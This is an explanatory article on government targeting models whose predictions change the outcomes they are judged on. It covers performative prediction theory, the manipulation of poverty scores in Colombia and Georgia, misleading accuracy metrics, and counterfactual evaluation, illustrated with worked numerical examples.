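# State targeting models whose predictions change the outcomes they are judged on

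## How can a government model change the outcome it predicts?

Governments don't have enough staff to check every tax return or visit every family at risk, so agencies rank cases and act on the ones at the top. Many now rank them with a targeting model, a statistical model that turns what an agency already knows about a case, such as past filings or complaints, into a score. The score is usually an estimate of the chance that something bad has happened or will happen. The action is whatever the agency then does about a selected case, such as an audit, an inspection, an investigation, a grant or a service.

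Tax offices have adopted AI fastest. In the OECD's *Tax Administration 2025* (2025), a survey of 58 advanced and emerging economies, 69% of tax administrations reported using AI in 2023, up from about 30% in 2018. Most administrations use it to assess risk or detect fraud, though not all of their AI use is targeting. Outside tax, the US agency that runs the public health insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid uses roughly 250 AI models and about 500 staff to review four to five million claims a day, according to Sidhu and Merluzzi's *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* (2026).

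Unlike a weather forecast, a targeting score affects its subject, because the agency acts on it and the action changes what happens next or what officials record. Machine-learning researchers use the term performative prediction for prediction that changes the distribution of the outcomes it is meant to predict. When a prediction about one person changes that person's outcome, they call this outcome performativity. In both cases, an agency that checks its scores against later results is partly checking them against the effects of its own actions.

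### One case, from score to retraining

Suppose a city food-safety agency has far more restaurants than inspectors. Its analysts collect several years of records and choose a label, the recorded outcome they will use to train and test a model. Their label is "customers reported food poisoning during the year". The city cares about people falling ill, and many of them never report it, so the label is already an imperfect measure.

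The trained model estimates a noodle bar's baseline risk, the chance of an outbreak if the agency does nothing, at 80%. That is above the agency's 70% cut-off, so an inspector visits in March, finds a broken refrigerator and orders a repair. Nobody falls ill. In December a clerk enters "no outbreak" for the noodle bar, and in January the analysts retrain the model on the year's records, including this one.

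Suppose that 100 restaurants closely resemble the noodle bar. Without visits, 80 of them would have outbreaks, but visits prevent 60 of those. The records then contain 20 outbreaks, although the model predicted 80, so an analyst who looks only at the records will conclude that the model overstated the risk fourfold. If the analysts retrain the model on that year alone, the new score for such restaurants will be 20%, well under the cut-off. Nobody will visit them the next year, 80 will have outbreaks, and the next retraining will put the score back at 80%. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's selections shape the data that the agency uses to judge or retrain it. Real agencies pool several years of data, which would reduce these swings but not remove their cause.

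### Measuring the model and measuring the action

Analysts normally report a model's held-out accuracy before putting it into use. This is how well the model predicts past cases that they set aside during training. Suppose they set aside 1,000 restaurants, of which 200 had an outbreak, and the model flags 150, of which 90 had one. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, here 90 of 150, or 60%. Recall is the share of real cases that the model flags, here 90 of 200, or 45%. The model is right about 83% of the restaurants, which is only slightly better than the 80% it would get by flagging none. A model is calibrated if its scores match the actual rates, so that about 30 of every 100 restaurants with a score of 30% have an outbreak.

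All of these compare scores with recorded events, so none of them measures what a visit achieves. Statisticians use potential outcomes for that. Each restaurant has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if the agency visits and Y(0) if it doesn't, and the difference between them is the treatment effect. The agency sees only one of the two, because it cannot both visit and not visit the same restaurant in the same year. Four invented restaurants, under the same 70% cut-off, illustrate the problem.

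| Restaurant | Score | Outbreak without a visit, Y(0) | Outbreak with a visit, Y(1) | Visited? | Outbreak on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noodle bar | 80% | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Grill | 75% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bakery | 40% | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Café | 10% | No | No | No | No |

The model flagged two restaurants and only one had a recorded outbreak, so its precision on the record is 50%. Judged against Y(0), the outcome it was meant to predict, both flags were right and its precision is 100%. Neither figure shows where visits help. The grill's outbreak comes from a supplier the inspector never meets, so the visit there was wasted, while a visit to the bakery would have prevented an outbreak.

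### Three channels from score to outcome

In the noodle bar case, the action changes the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) uses two close parallels from medicine to show that such a change can make a prediction either fail or come true. In the first, a hospital model forecasts that a patient will soon be readmitted, staff arrange follow-up care, and the patient stays well, so the prediction is self-defeating. In the second, a model forecasts that a patient will probably die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment in favour of supportive care, and the patient dies, so the prediction is self-fulfilling.

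An agency that exists to prevent harm wants its predictions of harm to be self-defeating, even though this makes a good model look inaccurate. Self-fulfilling predictions are more dangerous in a records system because they make a bad model look accurate, so nobody has a reason to check it. An analyst can't tell from the records alone which is happening. A flagged patient who dies might have died anyway, and finding out would require Y(0), the patient's outcome without the flag, which the hospital never observed.

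An action can also decide what gets recorded, even if it changes nothing else. Suppose the food-safety analysts had instead used the label "inspector found a serious violation". Two districts have 100 restaurants each, and one restaurant in five breaks the rules in both. Inspectors visit all 100 in the north and ten in the south, so they log about 20 violations in the north and two in the south. If the analysts treat unvisited restaurants as clean, the north looks ten times as risky. The retrained model then sends still more inspectors there, and the next year's records match its predictions even though conditions in the kitchens haven't changed. The same problem arises in tax enforcement, where an agency learns of evasion mostly through audits, and in lending, where banks see repayment only on the loans they approve. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for cases where outcomes are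 recorded only when somebody chose to act.

The remaining channel is anticipation, in which people learn or guess the rule and change what the agency will see before it scores them. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a patient who knows that "high-risk" people receive extra care and so exaggerates symptoms at the discharge interview.

### Colombia's poverty score

*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) describes anticipation on a national scale in Colombia in the 1990s. It examines the Census of the Poor, known as SISBEN, for which municipalities sent interviewers door to door between 1994 and 2003. A computer program combined each family's answers about housing, utilities, schooling and income into a score from 0, the poorest, to 100. Urban families who scored 47 or below qualified for subsidised health insurance. Like a targeting model, SISBEN used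 a cut-off to decide who could get a benefit, so it created the same incentives, although its score was a fixed weighted average rather than a trained model and estimated present poverty rather than a future event.

Some time after July 1997, the national planning agency explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, many families scored at or just under 47 and abruptly fewer scored just above it. This drop grew steeper through 2003. Camacho and Conover checked whether it had an innocent explanation. They applied the same formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which answers did not affect respondents' benefits, and found no such drop. They also counted the ways of reaching each score among some 16 billion possible combinations of answers, and found that the formula itself did not produce the drop. Nor did it seem to arise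 because municipalities reached their poorer neighbourhoods later.

Most of the evidence of cheating points to local officials, though there were also stories of people hiding assets and even borrowing children for the interview. In one municipality, interviewers were recorded as interviewing about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All of them had a score of 31, the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor. Across the country, Camacho and Conover identified around 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% fell below the cut-off, against about half of respondents in the 1993 survey. The recorded scores mostly matched the recorded answers, so whoever was cheating had generally altered the answers and let the program calculate the scores.

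Votes seem to have been the motive. The cliff was larger where mayoral races were closer, and that relationship held in the six months before an election but not in the comparison periods. The cliff was also somewhat smaller where newspapers circulated more widely, though this evidence is weaker. By the paper's rough estimate, about three million people had their scores changed, in a country of roughly 40 million.

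In the country of Georgia, households themselves adjusted to the scoring. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024), in *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation*, examined a cash-transfer programme in which payments drop sharply above a score of 65,000. Families' initial scores were distributed smoothly around that point. After a year, families could request a new assessment, and the share who did so jumped from about 10% to about 30% just above the cut-off. Reassessments started by the agency showed no such jump. When reassessed, these families reported fewer livestock and other rural assets, but the same land and buildings, which are harder to hide. McConnell and Millán-Quijano put the cost at a quarter of the programme's initial spending on the families they studied.

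Governments usually try to prevent manipulation by keeping the formula secret. Colombia tried this with a second census, begun in 2003, whose new formula it did not publish. Camacho and Conover cite later work documenting that people manipulated that one too. Governments still use scores of this type. For example, Peru's household targeting system, the subject of LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees*, assesses poverty to determine who is eligible for social support.

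### The older debate

Economists and sociologists were arguing about predictions that change their own outcomes long before anyone trained a model. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the argument to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who held in 1928 that economic theory and statistics alone could never make economic forecasting possible, because any forecast with enough authority would set off economic activity that altered the outcome. Twenty years later the sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) quotes his definition, which starts from "a false definition of the situation" that provokes behaviour which then makes it true. The belief must be false at first, as in a run on a sound bank, which would have survived if nobody had believed the rumour that it was failing.

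Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in separate work on election polls that year, replied to Morgenstern. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which the forecaster does not share and which therefore do not affect the outcome. If R(p) is the outcome after the forecaster publishes p, a public prediction comes true when R(p) = p. Suppose each extra point in a published forecast lowers the leading candidate's result by a quarter of a point, because supporters stay at home. If a forecast of 60% leads to a result of 55%, a forecast of 50% leads to 57.5%, and a forecast of 56% leads to 56%. The three economists proved that such a point always exists if the outcome is bounded and R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

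Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster can find it only by knowing R, including how far people will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that a forecaster may never learn this. Jordan (1980) showed in *On the predictability of economic events* that under uncertainty a statistically correct public prediction may not exist at all, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

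Government cut-offs break the continuity condition. Among the 100 restaurants like the noodle bar, any score of 70% or more brings a visit and leads to 20 outbreaks, and any lower score brings no visit and leads to 80, so no single score for all of them can be accurate. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that if the forecaster may choose predictions partly at random, calibrated predictions always exist, however abruptly outcomes respond, and an algorithm can find them efficiently. For the restaurants, that would mean giving a score of exactly 70% to one in six, chosen at random, and just under 70% to the rest. About 17 would get a visit and about 70 of the 100 would have an outbreak, so the scores would be calibrated when rounded to the nearest percentage point.

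Perdomo states that such predictions are often undesirable. For example, visiting all 100 restaurants would have left only 20 outbreaks but would also have made the 80% score look badly wrong.

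## What does the mathematics of performative prediction say?

Analysts studying predictions that change their own outcomes need separate definitions for a model that agrees with the records it helps to create and a model that makes few errors. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) supplied both and founded the field that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later surveyed.

### Risk, stability and optimality

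Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed source of data, so the best model is the one with the lowest average error on that data. The 2020 framework drops only that assumption. In its notation, θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, such as the weight on past complaints. A case z consists of its features x, which the agency knows beforehand, and its outcome y. The distribution map, D(θ), gives the mix of cases and outcomes that the agency will see if it uses model θ.

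A loss function, ℓ(z; θ), measures how badly model θ does on case z. A common choice is squared error, the square of the gap between the prediction and the outcome. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a prediction of 100% when nothing happens. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here E means the average over cases. The parameters θ appear twice because the model both makes the predictions and affects the data used to test them.

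A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data that its own use produced. An analyst who retrains a stable model on the year's records therefore gets the same model back.

An agency can check whether its model is stable by retraining it on its own files and seeing whether it changes, but it can't check whether the model is optimal this way, because the files don't contain the data that an untried model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the evidence an agency collects at one never contradicts its model, even if a much better one exists.

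### A worked example

Suppose the food-safety agency drops its cut-off and gives each restaurant inspection time in proportion to its score. A large group of restaurants look identical in the records, so they all get the same score, θ. Without inspections, 60% would have an outbreak. Each percentage point of score adds enough inspection time to lower the outbreak rate by half a percentage point, so the rate is 0.6 − 0.5θ.

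The analysts train their first model on records from before any inspections, and it gives a score of 0.6. Inspections based on that score lower the outbreak rate to 0.3, so the retrained model gives 0.3. The lower score leads to less inspection time, and the rate rises to 0.45. The next two rounds give 0.375 and 0.4125, and the score eventually settles at the stable score of 0.4, where the predicted and actual rates match because 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

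The most accurate score is slightly higher than the stable score of 0.4. If h is the outbreak rate, a score of θ has a squared error of (1 − θ)² in a share h of cases and θ² in the rest. Substituting h = 0.6 − 0.5θ gives a performative risk (the average squared error) of 0.6 − 1.7θ + 2θ², which is lowest at θ = 1.7/4 = 0.425.

| Score θ | Outbreak rate that follows | Squared error | What is special about it |
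|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 30% | 0.300 | The true baseline risk |
| 0.4 | 40% | 0.240 | Stable under retraining |
| 0.425 | 38.75% | 0.239 | Lowest squared error |
| 1 | 10% | 0.900 | Fewest outbreaks |

A score of 0.425 is slightly too high, since only 38.75% of the restaurants then have an outbreak. It is still more accurate than 0.4 because the extra inspections move the outbreak rate further from 50%, which makes outbreaks easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call improving accuracy this way steering, as opposed to learning. On the data at 0.4, raising the score to 0.425 increases the error by about 0.0006, but the resulting change in outcomes reduces it by about 0.0019.

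A score of 1 is a very inaccurate forecast, because nine in ten restaurants go on to have no outbreak, but it prevents five out of six outbreaks that would happen without inspections. (The example ignores the cost of inspectors' time, which would normally make a lower score best.) So the stable model, the most accurate model and the most useful model are different. Here the stable and most accurate scores are almost the same, and both lead to about four times as many outbreaks as the most useful one. An agency that retrained every year and saw its error fall from 0.30 to 0.24 would have no sign that anything was wrong, although outbreaks had risen from 30% to 40% over the same period.

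It also matters whether predicting a high risk lowers the risk or raises it. In the restaurants' case a high score lowers the risk, but Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also analyse a biased coin whose bias follows the forecast. The same model can describe a bank, here with invented numbers. Suppose 70% of the bank's riskier customers and 30% of its safer ones would default if it treated everyone alike. It charges the riskier group more, which raises that group's default rate by a fifth of a point for each point its score is above 50%. The reverse holds for the safer group. Retraining settles at a score of 75% for the riskier group, and 75% of them do default. The score with the lowest squared error is about 83%, which leads about 77% to default. A bank that cared only about accuracy would therefore exaggerate the riskier group's risk, and more of that group would default as a result.

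### When retraining settles

The best-known theorem in the 2020 paper gives a condition under which retraining must converge. It uses three quantities:

- ε (epsilon) is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters change by some amount, the data may shift by at most ε times that amount. The shift is the least probability that one would have to move, multiplied by the distance, to turn one distribution into the other. For a yes-or-no outcome in a single group it is just the difference between the two rates, so ε is 0.5 for the restaurants.
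- γ (gamma) measures how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point. A large γ means that the data clearly favour one model over its neighbours.
- β (beta) limits how much a change in the data can change the slope of the loss, and so how hard new data can pull on the model.

If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error with a single score, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. In the restaurant example, the distance from 0.4 halves each round, from 0.2 to 0.1 to 0.05.

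Convergence can still be slow. Shrinking a gap of 0.2 to 0.01 takes five rounds of retraining when ε is 0.5 but can take 59 when ε is 0.95, which is 59 years for an agency that retrains once a year.

If inspections are more effective, so that 0.5 becomes 1.2, and the outbreak rate cannot go below zero, retraining can cycle forever. From a score of 0.6 the rate falls to zero, the retrained model predicts zero, inspections stop, and the rate returns to 0.6. A stable score still exists, at about 0.27, but the stronger effect of inspections makes retraining move away from it. From 0.28, the scores run 0.264, 0.283, 0.260 and so on, with each swing 1.2 times the last.

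Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the theorem's assumptions doesn't hold. They also give an example in which the event is certain when the score is below one half and impossible otherwise. No stable model exists in that case, and retraining makes the score alternate between 0 and 1, as the noodle bar's did between 80% and 20%.

The paper also proves that stable and optimal models can't be far apart if the response is weak. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. For the restaurants that bound is 0.5, and the actual gap is 0.025. The result is sometimes a reason to accept a stable model as an easier-to-find substitute for an optimal one, but it concerns only the loss that the agency chose. If that loss is squared error, the result gives no assurance about outbreaks. Miller,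 Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) write in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stability has little bearing on whether a model has low performative risk. They propose estimating the response first and then minimising the risk directly. For the restaurants, the agency could recover the line 0.6 − 0.5θ by trying two scores in two districts, and then calculate the optimal score, provided that the response is a line and the districts are alike.

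### Outcome performativity

The distribution map allows a model to change anything about the data, which makes the map general but hard to work with. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) studies a narrower case, in which a person's features x stay fixed, the agency makes a prediction or decision ŷ, and the outcome then occurs with probability p\*(x, ŷ). If the agency takes the action when it predicts harm and not otherwise, the two values of p\* for a person are the chances of harm with and without the action, which are the averages of Y(1) and Y(0) among people with features x.

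Their leading example is the early-warning system that many American school districts use to find students who may not graduate. Suppose a school supports every student it predicts will drop out, and no others.

| Student | Chance of graduating if predicted to graduate (no support) | Chance of graduating if predicted to drop out (support) |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | 50% | 80% |
| Type B | 30% | 40% |

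Suppose a school wants as few wrong predictions as possible. For type A students, predicting graduation is right half the time and predicting dropout only 20% of the time, so the school predicts graduation and gives them no support, although they would benefit from it more than type B students. For type B it predicts dropout, which is right 60% of the time. With 100 students of each type, 110 predictions are right and 90 students graduate. A school that wants as many graduates as possible predicts that everybody will drop out, so everybody gets support. Only 80 of its predictions are right, but 120 students graduate.

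Kim and Perdomo call these two aims forecasting and steering, and express each as a loss function. For any loss, the best decision for a person is the ŷ with the lowest expected loss under p\*, so an agency that knew p\* could choose its goals later and find the right decision for each. Kim and Perdomo prove that, however complicated p\* is, a simpler function exists that is nearly as good for every loss in a collection. They call it a performative omnipredictor. Their method for learning it needs data with randomly assigned decisions, because one model's past records usually show only one decision for each kind of person.

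This simplification excludes Colombia's poverty score, where the features themselves changed. It also assumes that a person's outcome depends only on the prediction about that person. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that a school has limited resources, so helping one student may mean less help for another. Most public agencies that use these models are in the same position, because they adopted them to ration something.

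### Calibrated but uninformative

In one version of Perdomo's method for finding calibrated predictions, an algorithm scores cases one at a time. For each new case, it adds up how far outcomes ran above or below the scores in similar past cases and chooses the score at which those errors cancel out. The agency keeps every scoring rule the algorithm generates and draws one at random for each future case. The remaining miscalibration shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so quadrupling the cases halves it. The analyst can also require calibration within many subgroups chosen in advance.

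Perdomo then constructs a case in which the result is useless. The probability of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who picks at random between 50% and slightly more than 50% is calibrated, because the event happens half the time. But these forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes, and their squared error of 0.25 is the highest possible. A forecaster who always says 0% would have a squared error of 0.01, because the event would happen 1% of the time. One who always says 100% would have the same error, because the event would happen 99% of the time.

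If the event is an outbreak, Perdomo's accuracy figures understate the problem. Forecasts of 0% and 100% have the same squared error, but one leads to almost no outbreaks and the other to an outbreak almost every time. An agency that judged its model by squared error alone would have no reason to prefer either forecast.

### Assumptions that suit a public agency badly

The convergence theorem requires a smooth response, and cut-offs break that condition. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call such restrictions "patently false in practice". Even a smooth response doesn't guarantee convergence if it is strong. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that once εβ/γ is well above 1, finding a single stable model is in general as hard as a class of fixed-point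 problems with no known efficient method.

Randomisation avoids both obstacles. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, study "no-regret" algorithms, which update a model so that its average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. They prove that if an agency runs any such algorithm and then picks at random among the models it produced, the mixture is stable however people respond. Retraining on all past records, not just the latest year's, is a no-regret algorithm when the loss is squared error. In the example with a response of 1.2, it produces scores of 0.6, 0, 0.3, 0.28 and 0.276, which converge on the stable score that retraining on the latest year alone never reaches. This may partly explain why models appear stable at agencies that pool many years of data.

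For agencies with cut-offs, though, predictions can be stable while outcomes are poor. In the example of 100 restaurants with a 70% cut-off (20 have outbreaks with visits, 80 without), suppose the agency starts from a score of 80% and sets each later score by pooling all past years' records. It then visits only in years 1, 7, 13 and so on. In the long run it visits one year in six, and an average of 70 restaurants a year have outbreaks. No fixed score would have fitted those records appreciably better, so the sequence of scores is stable in Farina and Perdomo's sense.

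Farina and Perdomo's *Minimal Model Deployments* treats the number of models an institution must deploy, rather than the amount of data, as the scarce resource. Their method needs roughly d × log(1/ε) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and ε is now the permitted error. Earlier methods needed a number that grew as a power of 1/ε. For d = 20 and an error of 0.01, the new method needs about 90 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller terms. That would take a platform that updates its model every week about two years, and an agency that retrains annually about 90 years. Farina and Perdomo also prove that, for worst-case responses and high accuracy, no method can do much better.

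Methods that aim for the optimal model also need to know the response, and researchers have very little evidence about real responses. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no one who has built a real-world distribution map by deploying several models and recording what followed. Most experiments attach an invented response to a fixed data set, though a few studies of outcome performativity use real responses. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how to construct confidence intervals for a repeatedly retrained model, which matters when the parameter is a policy such as a tax rate. Its results still require ε < γ/β.

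Before training a model, developers can test whether predictions affect outcomes by assigning predictions at random and comparing the outcomes, as *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes. By the paper's formula, detecting a difference between outcome rates of 20% and 80% takes six cases per group, while detecting a difference between 20% and 22% takes about 3,200. These numbers are optimistic because the expected difference would only just reach statistical significance, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. The usual 80% chance of detection takes about twice as many cases. The test also assumes that the effect is the same for everybody, so it could miss a prediction that helps some people and harms others equally.

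The original framework assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever an agency deploys it. This assumption fits taxpayers poorly, because they may take years to learn how audits work. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe extensions in which the data also depend on last year's data, including one in which only a fraction of the population responds each year. If a fifth of the restaurants respond each year, and the analysts retrain on each year's results, the scores in the first example move from 0.6 to 0.54, 0.498 and 0.469, then approach 0.4 without overshooting. The unstable example also settles under the same delay, because each year's correction is smaller. Slow responses can therefore stabilize a model, but an evaluation after one year measures only a small part of its effect.

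Conditions also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) accounts for this by judging an agency against stable and optimal models that change over time. If a hot summer raised the restaurants' baseline risk from 0.6 to 0.7, the stable score would rise from 0.4 to about 0.47. An analyst who saw only the yearly records could easily blame the inspections for an increase caused by the weather.

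The basic theory has one decision maker, but a benefits office, a school and a social services department may all score the same struggling family. Suppose two agencies act on the same group, and each one's score lowers the harm rate by 0.6 points for every point it rises. Either agency's scores would converge if it acted alone. Together, a one-point rise in both scores lowers the harm rate by 1.2 points. If both agencies start from the same score and retrain every year on the shared outcome, their scores swing between 0 and 0.6. Farina and Perdomo's result on random mixtures extends to several decision makers and to data that depend on the whole history of past models. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) adds statistical inference for several institutions, using the example of banks whose loan models affect one another's applicants.

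## Why can accuracy on past cases mislead?

An agency usually decides whether to adopt a targeting model by testing it on past cases, before anyone has acted on its scores. High accuracy on held-out cases means that the model can reproduce the labels in the agency's files. This accuracy is a good guide to future cases only if the agency keeps treating people as it did when it collected those files, but agencies buy models to change how they treat people.

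The labels can also be misleading. Past actions may have changed the outcomes they record, the agency may have no labels for the cases it left alone, or the labels may record what officials decided rather than what people did. Once the model is in use, officials and the public may change their behaviour. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that developers judge most such systems by predictive accuracy, and that some accurate systems have failed to help the people they score.

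### One thousand tenants

Suppose a city wants to prevent evictions and has a model that scores 1,000 tenants. The model flags 200 of them, whose baseline risk of eviction within a year is 50%. The other 800 have a baseline risk of 10%. The city first does a dry run, in which nobody acts on the scores. That year 100 flagged tenants and 80 others are evicted, so precision is 100 out of 200, or 50%, and recall is 100 out of 180, or 56%.

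The next year, the city gives each flagged tenant a caseworker and money for rent arrears, which cuts their risk to 20%, and 40 of them lose their homes. Precision falls to 20%, and recall falls to 33%, or 40 of the 120 evictions. The programme has prevented 60 evictions, but a reviewer who compares the two years' figures might recommend dropping the model.

Suppose instead that the city warns the flagged tenants' landlords that the rent may stop, and some landlords start eviction proceedings sooner. The flagged tenants' risk rises to 60%, and 120 of them lose their homes. Precision and recall both rise to 60%, because the city's warnings made its predictions come true for 20 more people.

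| What the city does about flagged tenants | Flagged tenants evicted | Other tenants evicted | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 50% | 56% | 0.72 |
| Provides caseworkers and money | 40 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 20% | 33% | 0.58 |
| Warns their landlords | 120 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 60% | 60% | 0.75 |

Developers often quote a single figure, the AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen tenant who lost their home had a higher score than a randomly chosen tenant who kept theirs, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

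*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can harm patients while its AUC stays the same or rises. In its example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects, so it decides to treat only those with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they lose the treatment, although their tumours respond better to it.

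Suppose, for illustration, that 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive for six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it. Under the new policy, 20 fewer patients survive, but the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

A rising AUC can be a good or a bad sign, depending on who received help before. If nobody did and the agency now helps high-risk cases, as in the tenants' example, a rise means that the change did harm and a fall means that it did good. If everybody did and the agency now helps only high-risk cases, a rise means that the change did good and a fall means that it did harm. The proof covers only models that divide people by one yes-or-no feature, where the earlier policy was to help everyone or no one. Van Amsterdam's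 team offers the rule for reviewing a model already in use, not as a substitute for a trial.

Good calibration is not reassuring either. The same paper proves that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for people who were unaffected by the change. The flagged tenants' score of 50% was right in the dry run, but it will still be right the next year only if the caseworkers have no effect.

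### When past actions altered the labels

The dry run gave the city a year of outcomes that the programme had not affected. Most agencies don't have such a year because they were already acting on cases before they had a model. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) describes an example, based on a study from Pittsburgh, in which a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia gave lower scores to patients with a history of asthma. Doctors had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did better than other pneumonia patients. The scores were accurate on past cases because the asthmatic patients had all received that care. A hospital that used the scores to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that made asthmatic patients low-risk.

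*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to train and test models on such data, using calls to the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide whether to screen in each call, which means opening an investigation. In an invented group of 100 similar calls, workers screen in 60. Within six months, 12 of those 60 families are the subject of another call, as are 20 of the 40 families that weren't investigated.

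A model trained on all 100 families estimates a risk of 32%. A model trained only on the 40 estimates 50%, which is the baseline risk if the two groups are otherwise alike. A call worker deciding whether to step in needs the 50% figure. Coston and colleagues call a model of the recorded outcome observational and a model of baseline risk counterfactual. In an ordinary test, the counterfactual model would appear to overestimate risk, because it predicts 50 repeat calls and the records contain 32.

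Testing it only on the 40 uninvestigated families isn't a reliable alternative, since workers usually leave alone the families with less on file. Coston and colleagues therefore estimate what would have happened to every family without an investigation:

estimate = s + (1 − T)/(1 − π) × (Y − s)

Here s is a predicted baseline risk, T is 1 if workers investigated and 0 if they didn't, π is the chance that they would investigate such a family, and Y is 1 if another call came in. In the group of 100, π is 0.6, so each uninvestigated family stands in for 2.5 families. Suppose s is wrongly set at 40%. It then predicts 16 repeat calls among the 40 uninvestigated families, but there were 20. The formula multiplies the difference of four by 2.5, which adds ten repeat calls per 100 families and corrects the average estimate to 50%. Statisticians call this method doubly robust because it works if either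 s or π is right.

Coston and colleagues simulated 100,000 cases in which they knew both potential outcomes. The observational model scored higher than the counterfactual model on the ordinary test, although the counterfactual model was better. The doubly robust test gave the result closest to the truth. On more than 30,000 real Allegheny calls, the observational model scored higher on the ordinary test, the two models scored about the same on a test of uninvestigated families alone, and the counterfactual model scored higher on the doubly robust test.

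Nobody knows the true baseline risk of the real families, so Coston and colleagues also compared the scores with what social workers did later. If the county had used the observational model to screen in half of all calls, it would have screened out nearly half of the cases in which social workers later removed a child from home, compared with 27% under the counterfactual model. This check assumes that social workers judge risk well, and it uses one agency decision to test a model built for another.

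The choice of test also affects judgements about fairness. Coston and colleagues imagine a class in which tutoring guarantees a pass but clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will appear to make more false alarms about boys, because the boys it flagged passed with the tutor's help. In Allegheny, the ordinary test made the counterfactual model look poorly calibrated by race, because workers were more likely to investigate Black families and investigation lowered the recorded risk. On the doubly robust test, the model was well calibrated for both Black and white families.

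All these results assume that the files contain everything that influenced both the worker's decision and the outcome, which no analyst can check from the files. If workers screened in some calls because the caller sounded frightened, and nobody wrote that down, the 40 families they left alone were safer than the 60 they screened in, so the group's true baseline risk is above 50%. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such factors produces inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. It lists the work by Coston and colleagues among the methods that assume no such factors exist.

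### When unselected cases have no label

Every Allegheny case has a label, because a family can be the subject of another call whether or not anyone investigated the last one. Other fields have only selective labels. Suppose the city's 1,000 homes might have unsafe wiring, which nobody notices without an inspection. Inspectors visit the 200 flagged homes and find faults in 100. Precision is 50%, but recall could be as low as 11% or as high as 100%, because anywhere from none to all of the other 800 homes could have faults. Analysts who treat unvisited homes as safe will report 100% recall.

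Medical researchers have studied a version of this problem, called verification bias, since at least 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). Doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients who already seem ill, so if researchers use only those patients to estimate a cheaper test's accuracy, the estimate can be wrong for everyone else.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) formalised the problem for machine learning, using bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would miss court only if the judge releases that person. Judges also notice things that the files omit, so a released defendant may be a lower risk than a detained one with an identical file. The paper's solution, contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others.

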